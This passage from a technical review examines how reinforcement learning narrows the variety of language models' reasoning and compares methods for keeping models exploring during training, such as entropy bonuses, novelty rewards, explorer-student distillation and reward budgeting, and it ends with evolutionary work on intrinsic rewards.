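The researchers also labelled each part of the model's reasoning by its purpose. During reinforcement learning, the average number of calculation passages per answer rose from 4.6 to 8.1. Passages where the model proposed a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and those where it abandoned an approach and returned to an earlier point fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The model solved more problems while trying fewer alternatives within each answer. Adding a reward for unusual correct solutions restored much of this lost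 behaviour and raised pass@32 to 36 per cent, so the alternatives probably had some value.

### Variety, confidence and unrelated tasks

Jin and colleagues found that their maths-trained Qwen model produced more repetitive text in runs with lower entropy. They counted how many short word sequences in its answers were distinct, and this count followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. A lower count could mean that the model had fewer different ideas or only that its phrasing was less varied.

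The model also became overconfident. Before training, it usually gave correct answers a higher average probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answer was correct. Rewarding low entropy made the overconfidence worse, and rewarding high entropy reduced it.

Jin and colleagues then measured the model's uncertainty about each next token in the prompts themselves. It fell for both maths prompts and prompts from an instruction-following test, but more for maths. This uncertainty was almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 on three maths tests.

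The scores show more clearly how maths training affected other tasks. These are the results before and after GRPO with one update per batch:

| Test | Average accuracy before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Five maths tests, averaged | 20.4% → 44.1% | 68.4% → 74.4% |
| Coding | 3.6% → 7.9% | 30.2% → 33.5% |
| Following instructions | 22.7% → 30.2% | 80.5% → 72.9% |

Only the instruction test shows the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found, in which average accuracy improves but the model can solve fewer problems. Narrowing from maths training could therefore spread to an unrelated task, but it didn't spread to coding.

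In maths, pass@64 rose even though entropy fell. Sixty-four attempts may have been too few for the base model to catch up. Jin and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.6 in the main experiments by Yue and colleagues, and the higher temperature may have caused the base model to make more mistakes. With four updates per batch, average pass@64 in maths was lower, at 71.3 per cent, and on the MATH500 test it was 90.8 per cent, below the base model's 95.6 per cent.

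### Sameness in open-ended writing

A language model that always suggests the same story is a poor source of ideas, though one method may be enough for solving an equation. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied this loss of variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Compared with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it made models better at handling unfamiliar inputs but substantially reduced the variety of their outputs.

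Different models can also give answers that resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on open-ended requests from real users. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers often gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

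Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model, as preference training can. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) followed models through supervised fine-tuning on maths solutions. Later versions had higher pass@1 but lower pass@k than early ones, so the trade-off appeared before any reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning can also add variety. In a puzzle experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, it taught the model to propose ideas and abandon them, and reinforcement learning then suppressed both habits.

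The effect of a training stage therefore depends on what the model learns from as well as the method. None of these comparisons explains why separately developed models converge on the same metaphor, since training could make each model less varied without making them all favour rivers. Similar pretraining text, similar human preferences or training on other models' outputs could each contribute to the convergence, but measuring how much would require an experiment that varies them one at a time.

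### Wrong answers, rewording and real alternatives

Entropy doesn't distinguish between correct and wrong answers. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate them by splitting the entropy of a model's complete answers into three parts:

H(answers) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(correct answers) + (1 − p) × H(wrong answers)

Here p is the chance that an answer is correct. The first part measures uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, and the other two measure the variety among its correct answers and among its mistakes.

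Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a measure called effective entropy, which leaves out the wrong answers:

effective entropy = −Σ r(o) p(o) log₂ p(o)

The sum runs over all possible answers o. r(o) is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p(o) is its probability. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and eight possible wrong answers, and the wrong answers are equally likely:

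| Model | Chance of each correct solution | Total entropy | Effective entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% and 25% | 3.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| After training, both kept | 45% and 45% | 1.67 bits | 1.04 bits |
| After training, one lost | 90% and 0% | 0.77 bits | 0.14 bits |

In the second row, total entropy has fallen by almost half, but the model still uses both solutions equally often and makes far fewer mistakes. So a fall in entropy doesn't always mean a model has lost useful exploration. Effective entropy stays about the same here but drops sharply when one solution disappears.

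Effective entropy can still mislead, because it combines the chance of being correct with the variety of correct answers. If a model has only one correct solution, its effective entropy is 0.5 bits when it gives that solution half the time and 0.14 bits when it does so 90 per cent of the time, although the variety is the same.

Effective entropy also treats two wordings of the same proof as different answers. Token entropy, the average that training programs usually record, has the same problem. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that long answers contain many formatting and connecting words that have little influence on the solution. A model that switches freely between "so" and "therefore" can keep its token entropy up while always solving a problem the same way.

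Fu and colleagues therefore measured strategies separately when they tested a training method that rewards effective entropy. They compared a model trained this way with one trained with GRPO, using equal numbers of correct answers to MATH500 problems that both had solved, and found more distinct strategies with their method.

Yu and colleagues grouped correct, soundly reasoned solutions by their main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over the groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a 90 to 10 split counts as about 1.4. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six algorithms. Every trained model had a lower effective number of strategies than its base model, but kept between 84 and almost 100 per cent of it.

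One of these algorithms, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but the larger GTPO model kept most of the variety that mattered for solving MATH500 problems. It retained 86 per cent of its effective number of strategies. Its accuracy on MATH500 when it always took its most likely token rose from 36.0 to 71.0 per cent, while its pass@64 fell from 94.8 to 89.6 per cent.

Wrong answers account for some of the difference. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions and found that the wrong ones had higher token entropy in all 12 trained models, clearly in ten. A model that replaces wrong answers with right ones will therefore tend to have lower entropy even if it keeps every strategy.

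Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six smaller models and 1.00 across five larger ones. With so few models and only one training run each, these correlations are weak evidence that keeping more strategies improves pass@64.

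## Keeping language models exploring during training

Most methods for keeping a language model's answers varied act only during training. The finished model keeps only its weights and a sampling temperature, so exploration that depended on a bonus or a clipping limit lasts only if the weights encode it. Researchers could test this directly by removing the method and counting how many approaches the model still tries. Many instead report accuracy or pass@k, which can both rise without any gain in variety.

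### Rewarding entropy directly

The simplest remedy adds policy entropy to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = expected task reward + α × H

The number α is the entropy coefficient. An entropy bonus is difficult to use with a language model because the vocabulary is very large and almost every token is wrong at any given point. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and only two of them would begin a sensible next step. If each has a probability of 0.5, entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum when the model chooses only sensible tokens. If the model moves 5 per cent of the probability onto the other 99,998 tokens, entropy rises to 1.43 nats. The bonus has roughly doubled, but all the added tokens are useless. The model's chance of writing 100 tokens in a row without a useless one is now 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

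The entropy bonus is also the same whichever token the model picks. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *CDE* that entropy at a position depends only on the probabilities there, so a confident mistake earns the same bonus as an unlikely choice that turns out well.

A more selective method, SIREN, avoids some of this waste. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that SIREN considers only the most likely tokens, and only at positions where the model is uncertain. It also targets a controlled level of entropy instead of the maximum. If it considered only the most likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability, the useless tokens in the example would earn nothing.

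Jia and colleagues also tested whether the effects of an ordinary entropy bonus last after it is removed. They trained Qwen3-8B three times with GRPO. For the first 500 steps, one run had an entropy bonus in the objective, another had one in the reward, and the third had none. All three then trained for 500 more steps without a bonus. Both bonuses raised entropy, but after they were removed, the first two runs drifted back towards the behaviour of the third and levelled off at no higher accuracy. The extra exploration therefore depended on the bonus. The test used only one run of each kind and a single coefficient of 0.01, so it does not show whether a different bonus would have had a lasting effect.

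### Restraining individual tokens

To keep the model exploring, DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 instead of adding a reward for entropy. If every batch raises a token's probability by the full amount the limit allows, a token that starts at 0.01 needs 22 batches to reach 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The higher limit helps useless tokens become more likely only if they happen to appear in a good answer.

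Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain the likely tokens instead. Both use the group's covariance formula to calculate how much each token contributes to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves some of the largest contributors out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in but penalizes changes to their probabilities.

In a summary for users of the verl training library, verl's *Recipe* (2025), Cui and colleagues give these average scores on seven maths tests:

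| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the larger model's gain came from hard competition problems. It scored 21.8 on AIME 2024 with GRPO and 36.8 with KL-Cov, while its score on the easier MATH-500 rose only from 84.2 to 84.6. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. The scores show that the restraint helped the model learn, but they don't measure whether the finished model tries more approaches to a problem.

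In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) found a higher upper limit harmful in all four settings where they trained agents, and left it out. The agents were trained to write code, operate a phone, call software tools and tidy a simulated house.

### Adjusting the bonus during training

A fixed entropy coefficient, α, is hard to choose because a small one lets entropy collapse and a large one fills the answers with noise. With an adaptive coefficient, the designer sets a target entropy, and the program raises α when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. Jin and colleagues used a simple version that rewarded entropy only when it was below its starting level.

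If a controller holds entropy near a target until the last training step, the finished model should have roughly that entropy. But the controller regulates only the amount of randomness, so the model's varied outputs may be different wordings of one solution. The withdrawal test by Jia and colleagues also suggests that entropy would fall again if training continued without the controller.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (*Long-MDR*, 2026) intervene only after entropy has collapsed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. An early choice of what to look up can determine the rest of the search, so a small loss of randomness at each step can rule out many possible searches.

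The program detects a collapse when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising, because a fall in entropy alone may mean that the agent has learned something. It then restores the last checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate until the reward levels off again.

In the main run, training resumed from step 20 and the validation score kept improving. This is weak evidence for the entropy bonus, because the learning rate changed at the same time. The training schedule also gradually increased the number of rounds of tool use, and the final validation test allowed 75. The score measures correct answers, not whether the agent's searches became more varied.

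### Rare answers and unfamiliar hidden states

A novelty bonus needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos (2025) applied the optimism of UCB to final answers, so a model gets a larger bonus for an answer it has rarely given. If a model has answered "12" ninety times and "15" ten times, a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has given that answer, is about 0.11 for "12" and 0.32 for "15".

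A bonus for rare final answers is easy to compute when the answers are numbers, but two different proofs of the same result earn the same bonus. Once the model has found the right number, any rarer number that earns a larger bonus is wrong. Szot and colleagues could not use this bonus for their agents because an unlimited number of action sequences can lead to the same goal.

Tuyls and colleagues reward unfamiliar hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested a version of this bonus:

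bonus = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

Σ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over earlier correct answers

Here φ is an answer's average hidden state, scaled to length one, and I is the identity matrix. If each earlier answer pointed in one of a few perpendicular directions, the bonus for a direction with n earlier answers would be 1/√(n + 1). The formula therefore works like a bonus based on visit counts, except that an answer partly resembling earlier ones gets a partly reduced bonus.

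Random network distillation can compute its exploration bonus from a language model's hidden states instead of game screens. When Szot and colleagues added this bonus to failed attempts at coding problems, token entropy rose but the agent did worse than with plain GRPO. They note that a coding agent can vary its syntax without changing what the program does.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare answers by sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. A correct answer earns:

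bonus = 1 − its highest similarity to any stored answer to the same question

Exact repeats and wrong answers earn no bonus. The program adds the bonus after GRPO calculates the advantages, so the bonus still favours unusual answers when every answer in a group is correct and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps and averaged the results over six maths tests. The novelty bonus alone raised pass@1 from GRPO's 47.1 per cent to 51.1, and pass@16 from 66.4 to 70.6. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from a promising point in an earlier attempt, scored 52.0 and 73.2. Restarting without the novelty bonus lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points compared with GRPO, possibly because the model explored fewer starting points. The bonus is not applied during the tests, so the model has learned to solve more problems within 16 attempts, but pass@16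 alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from more varied attempts.

### The model's own surprise

Dai and colleagues first tried to count answers by hash code, as Tang and colleagues had done with game screens. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts said little about which reasoning was new. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), uses the model's own probabilities instead. For an answer of T tokens:

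B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, and it is high when the model was unlikely to write that answer. The total reward is:

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the task reward, ω is the bonus weight, α scales the surprise, and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1 and κ is 2. A very surprising correct answer earns 1.5, and a familiar one might earn 1.1. A very surprising mistake earns −0.5, and a confident one might earn −0.9. Training therefore most strongly reinforces unusual successes and discourages confident mistakes.

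CDE's other bonus uses PPO's critic, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, called value heads, and trained each on a different random sample of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this standard deviation estimates a count-based bonus. The bonus fell steadily during training as similar answers recurred.

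Adding the perplexity bonus to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four maths tests from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. Adding the other bonus, which uses multiple value heads, to PPO raised it from 46.5 to 48.5 per cent with four heads and to 48.6 per cent with sixteen, so the extra heads added almost nothing.

The schedule for ω made a large difference to the perplexity bonus:

| Bonus weight during training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 on AIME 2024 |
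|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Gradual linear decrease | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Gradual cosine decrease | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 | 48.5 |

A permanent CDE bonus did not improve average accuracy, and entropy kept fluctuating. The best schedule removed the bonus before training ended, and the model kept its advantage. This differs from what happened when Jia and colleagues removed an entropy bonus, perhaps because CDE's bonus responds to particular successes and mistakes. But the two experiments used different models and settings, so they can't establish why the results differed.

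The finished CDE model is more accurate, but the evidence that it explores more is weak. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in pass@16 there is about two problems. With the same schedule, pass@16 rose by only about one point on AIME 2025 and fell by about two points on another competition test. The value heads are part of the critic, which the finished model doesn't use, so they have no role after training.

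### Surprise measured against a frozen model

CDE measures surprise with a model that keeps changing, so an answer's measured novelty changes too. Maniparambil and colleagues instead measured surprise with a frozen copy of their model from before reinforcement learning. They gave unusual correct solutions a bonus based on the 100 tokens in each answer that were least likely under the frozen copy. The average over all tokens was nearly the same for every answer, because answers were about 25,000 tokens long and most of those tokens were predictable.

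For each correct answer to a question, the program then takes the answer's surprise, subtracts the average for all the correct answers, divides by their standard deviation, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1. A bonus based on visit counts shrinks with practice, but this one is relative, so an unusually surprising correct answer earns a bonus however many times the model has seen the question, as long as the correct answers still differ.

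Each run took about 70 hours on eight B200 GPUs, or 560 GPU-hours, with or without the bonus. The bonus raised pass@1 only from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent on the very hard maths problems where it had raised pass@32 by seven points. On one of the four puzzle types used in training, the success rate was 46 per cent with the bonus and 79.5 per cent without it.

Maniparambil and colleagues also examined the finished model's reasoning without the bonus. Passages that abandoned an approach were as common as before reinforcement learning, and tentative ideas had recovered to about 60 per cent of their earlier rate. This is direct evidence that some exploration stayed in the model, but that exploration may not explain much of the gain. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, the sequences of steps the researchers associated with changing course appeared in only 3 of 24 successful attempts and 8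 of 488 failures. The maths results come from a checkpoint after only 15 steps of reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the exploration would last through longer training.

### An explorer and a student

Each of these bonuses changes the model that people will later use. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that this is risky because a maths reward can't detect damage to the model's other knowledge. When they added a bonus based on random network distillation to DAPO, average maths scores fell by about half a point in three models. Scores on tests of general abilities fell slightly below those of the starting model.

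Their alternative, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), uses two copies of the starting model:

1. The explorer trains with DAPO and a novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps correct answers that end within the length limit and don't repeat themselves in loops. It selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student learns to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning.
4. The student then trains with DAPO on correctness alone, and the researchers discard the explorer.

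Only the explorer earns anything for novelty:

explorer reward = correctness + λ × novelty, if the answer is correct + length penalty

Correctness is 1 or −1, λ is the weight of the novelty bonus, and the length penalty applies to answers close to the limit. The novelty bonus uses random network distillation on hidden states from three of the model's layers. Rewarding novelty in wrong answers made training unstable, because the explorer could earn reward for novel answers that made no sense.

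The explorer gets 200 updates and the student 100, for the same total as an ordinary 300-update DAPO run. Each update uses 64 answers. The full method divides the same budget among several explorers and repeats the cycle, starting each round from the previous student. Over four rounds, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five maths tests, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
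|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO, 300 updates | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, 1,200 updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full method | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

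One round of ExpDis beat DAPO runs that had four times as many updates, for every model and on both measures, so extra updates don't explain its advantage, at least up to that length. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the ExpDis student also imitates short, carefully filtered answers and the DAPO runs don't. A fairer test of the bonus would repeat the same four steps with an explorer whose novelty weight, λ, is zero, but the reported weights range only from 0.25 to 2.

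Other experiments show that the stages depend on one another. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1 per cent with DAPO and 52.8 with one round of ExpDis. Removing either the filter or the student's own reinforcement learning lowered the ExpDis score to 49.8. The type of bonus mattered less. The bonus adapted from Tuyls and colleagues averaged 48.1 per cent on the five tests, compared with 48.9 for random network distillation.

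Punjwani and Goldblum also measured variety in the finished models. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, they grouped answers that used the same approach and divided the number of groups by the number of answers:

| Method | Token entropy | Approaches per answer | Distinct final answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.237 | 0.100 | 8.94 |
| DAPO, 300 updates | 0.251 | 0.096 | 8.50 |
| DAPO, 1,200 updates | 0.265 | 0.091 | 8.46 |
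| ExpDis, one round | 0.306 | 0.120 | 9.93 |
| ExpDis, full method | 0.391 | 0.143 | 9.44 |

The finished student used more approaches than the starting model, although nobody had rewarded the student itself for novelty. This is good evidence that exploration can pass from the training setup into the model, at least for a small model on one set of problems. The count includes approaches from wrong answers, so some of the added ones may be useless. In the DAPO runs, token entropy rose while the number of approaches fell, so entropy was a misleading measure of exploration there.

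Making the explorer's answers more varied doesn't always make the student's more varied. At λ = 2, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers to each AIME problem, at least 22 of them wrong. Its student averaged only 7.9, fewer than the starting model. The filter protected the student from the explorer's mistakes, but the student picked up little of the explorer's variety.

### Varying plans instead of words

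Szot and colleagues' Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE) keeps part of the exploration in the training program. The agent writes a short plan before each action, and the program samples the plan at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one. If the program sampled everything at a high temperature, an agent operating a phone might tap the same button in slightly different places, whereas varied plans lead it to different buttons.

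During training, the program also shows the agent some plans from earlier attempts at the same task. It asks the agent to correct a failed plan, or to write a new one inspired by a successful plan. The researchers test the finished agent without showing it any earlier plans.

In the coding environment, the starting model solved 69 per cent of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With single attempts, SGE had a success rate of 73 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best competing method. An entropy bonus and random network distillation both increased token entropy, but neither took the agent past the starting model's limit. SGE succeeded on 29.2 per cent of new coding tasks and 36.7 per cent of new phone tasks, compared with 22.0 and 21.9 per cent for GRPO.

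The trained SGE agents also had higher pass@k than their starting models, even at values of k where more attempts no longer helped those models. They had learned to solve new tasks without needing the reminders. Pass@k counts solved tasks, so these scores don't show whether the agents' plans are more varied. The method also needs a capable starting model, since it barely helped one with 600 million parameters.

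### Paying less for repeated success

Reward budgeting, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, needs no measure of novelty or entropy. Each question has a fixed total reward, which the correct answers share. The table shows how far apart this puts a correct and a wrong answer in a group of eight, with a budget of 1. For comparison, it gives the difference in advantage under the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation:

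| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 0.14 |

GRPO separates correct from wrong answers as strongly when seven of eight are correct as when only one is. Reward budgeting reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones, so it puts less pressure on the model to perfect a method that already works.

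The sharing rule is closely related to pass@k. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct and G the number of answers in a group. If each of k correct answers earns 1/k and the program subtracts no baseline, the expected update follows the slope of this objective:

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@G/G

The slope with respect to p is [1 − (1 − p)^G]/p. For groups of eight (G = 8), the slope is about 7.7 when p is 0.01 and 2.0 when p is 0.5. For ordinary accuracy, the slope is always 1.

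Jia and colleagues report gains of up to 12.5 points on AMC23 and 10 points on AIME over several baselines, using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. On a 30-problem AIME test, 10 points is three problems. Entropy often fell further with reward budgeting while accuracy improved. The method can therefore keep a model learning for longer without making it more random, and its accuracy gains don't show that the finished model explores more.

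In another experiment, Jia and colleagues varied the size of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the smallest ratio, accuracy took longest to level off but ended lowest, so gentler training alone is not enough.

Training can also aim for pass@k directly, by rewarding the model when at least one of K answers is correct. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) start from the expected improvement of each answer, which is how much it adds on average to the best of K − 1 others. Suppose K is 4 and the group has eight answers. If only one is correct, it always adds 1. If two are correct, each adds 1 only when the three others chosen at random are all wrong, so its expected improvement is 20/35, or 0.57. If six are correct, any three others include a correct one, so the expected improvement is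 zero.

An earlier method, PKPO, used this number as the advantage. Since the number is never negative, PKPO raises the probability of correct answers but never directly lowers that of wrong ones. MaxPO, developed by Takashiro and colleagues, subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group sum to zero, which reduces random variation in the updates. On five maths tests, MaxPO improved pass@256 over PKPO by 5.2 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4 per cent with Llama 3.2 3B. Szot and colleagues point out that a model still learns nothing from training for pass@k unless at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

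Training a model to succeed in at least one of several attempts can also make randomness worth keeping. Suppose method A solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, method B solves the other 40 per cent, and the model can't tell in advance which it needs. With one attempt, the model does best by always choosing A. With two independent attempts, it does best by choosing A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, which raises pass@2 from 60 per cent to 76 but lowers pass@1 from 60 per cent to 52. The best policy for two attempts has an entropy of 0.97 bits however long training continues, because varying the method increases the task reward. If the designer later trains the model for single attempts, always choosing A becomes the best policy again.

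## Whether selection for task success keeps curiosity in the reward

In most of the methods so far, a person decided to reward exploration. Suppose instead that a program tests many rewards and keeps whichever one makes agents most successful at the task, with no credit for exploring itself. The program should then keep a reward for exploring only if it helps agents succeed, or at least does them little harm.

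### The optimal reward problem

Researchers call this search the optimal reward problem, although Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, described it without using that name. Their model was evolution, which selects animals for how well they reproduce but gives them built-in rewards for eating, playing and exploring. The search has an outer loop, which chooses the reward, and an inner loop, in which an agent learns from it:

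1. The program proposes a reward function r.
2. A new agent learns from r for one lifetime, which is a fixed number of steps.
3. The program scores that lifetime on a separate measure called fitness, such as the number of meals eaten. The agent never receives this score.
4. After many lifetimes in varied environments, the program keeps the r with the highest average fitness.

In symbols, with h for everything that happens in a lifetime and F(h) for its fitness:

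best reward = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

One of the candidate reward functions always matches the fitness measure exactly, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one on average. It can do better because fitness is measured over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it wastes while still learning.

### Worms in three corridors

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, tested whether this kind of search would select a lasting reward for exploration. Their agent lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

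The agent could see a worm only when both were on the same square. It recorded what had followed each action in each situation, used these records to plan, and always took the action that looked best. It had no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

The candidate rewards had two parts:

r = w₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part is 0 for repeating an action immediately, 0.9 for an action the agent last took ten steps ago, and 0.99 after a hundred steps. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, it recovers whenever the agent stays away. The researchers searched over the two weights and averaged the results over 200 sequences of worm locations:

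| Reward | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best reward function, the agent earned 0.89 for taking an action it had not taken for ten steps, about six times what it earned for eating. It kept searching the corridors in turn and ate a worm about every 24 steps.

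The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck. Based on its records, it expected food where it had eaten before, but the next worm was always somewhere else. More training on the same reward would not have helped, because the agent's observations left out information it needed. The bonus for neglected actions partly made up for the missing memory.

### Memory, foresight and time

If the bonus compensates for a weakness, an agent without that weakness should not need it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the same corridors over 200,000 steps. The agent with the bonus ate a worm about every 13 steps, while an agent that tracked which corridors it had checked, and planned accordingly, ate one about every 9.

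They also varied how far ahead an agent could plan, this time letting it see the worm from anywhere. Reaching a worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead. An agent that planned only three steps ahead often had no basis for choosing between actions, because none led to food within three steps. A bonus for neglected actions kept it moving systematically until a worm came within range. In some cases the bonus helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, no bonus could improve on rewarding it only for eating. The bonus also didn't help an agent that couldn't plan at all, because that agent ignored every reward and moved at random.

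Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, state the general result that choosing the best reward helps only agents with some limitation. They add that searching for a reward uses computing time the agent could have spent planning. In their experiments, splitting a fixed amount of computing time between reward search and planning could still beat spending it all on planning.

A short life is another limitation. Singh, Lewis and Barto put agents in a larger grid with two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before it escaped. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. This difference led agents to practise opening boxes before there was food, so they could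 start eating as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn about the boxes after that.

Singh and colleagues contrast the lasting effect of the reward for opening boxes with the effect of potential-based shaping, which eventually disappears with training. If the reward had lost its effect before food appeared, the agents might have stopped opening boxes too soon.

The search also limited how strong such a reward could be. Some candidates made agents keep both boxes open more often than the best reward did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. In another experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, agents could not eat while thirsty, but drinking did not itself count towards fitness. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward also penalized thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04 per step. When a reward favored avoiding thirst too strongly, agents drank so often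 that they ate too little.

### A reward that learns when to stop

Trying thousands of rewards one by one works only when each has a few parameters. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function. The network receives the agent's whole history, including its past task rewards, and outputs a reward at every step. The agent trains on this learned reward, never directly on the task reward.

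The program calculates how a small change in the reward network's output would have changed the agent's policy, and how that would have changed the task reward the agent earned later in life. It then adjusts the network to increase the total task reward over the agent's lifetime. Tracing the effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the program follows five updates and uses a second network to estimate the rest. Each new lifetime starts with an untrained agent, so only the reward network carries over.

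In one environment, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward first encouraged the agent to visit new places. Once the agent found the goal, the reward encouraged it to return directly instead of exploring, because the network had learned over many lifetimes that there was only one goal. Hand-designed bonuses based on visit counts or ICM's prediction error also helped agents search, but they interfered with exploitation after the agents found the goal.

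In a second environment, the agent collected one of three objects in each of 50 episodes. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stayed fixed within a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. In the researchers' example, the learned reward sent the agent to A and C in the first two episodes, then back to whichever was better. It discouraged B throughout, although B's exact value was also unknown.

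The averages show why this increases total reward. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so an agent with only one episode should choose C. Always choosing C for 50 episodes gives 12.5 on average. Trying A and C once each and then keeping the better one gives about 19.3, because the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average. Zheng and colleagues found that the network was less effective here when trained to maximize reward within single episodes instead of over a lifetime. Removing its access to the agent's history also made it much less effective.

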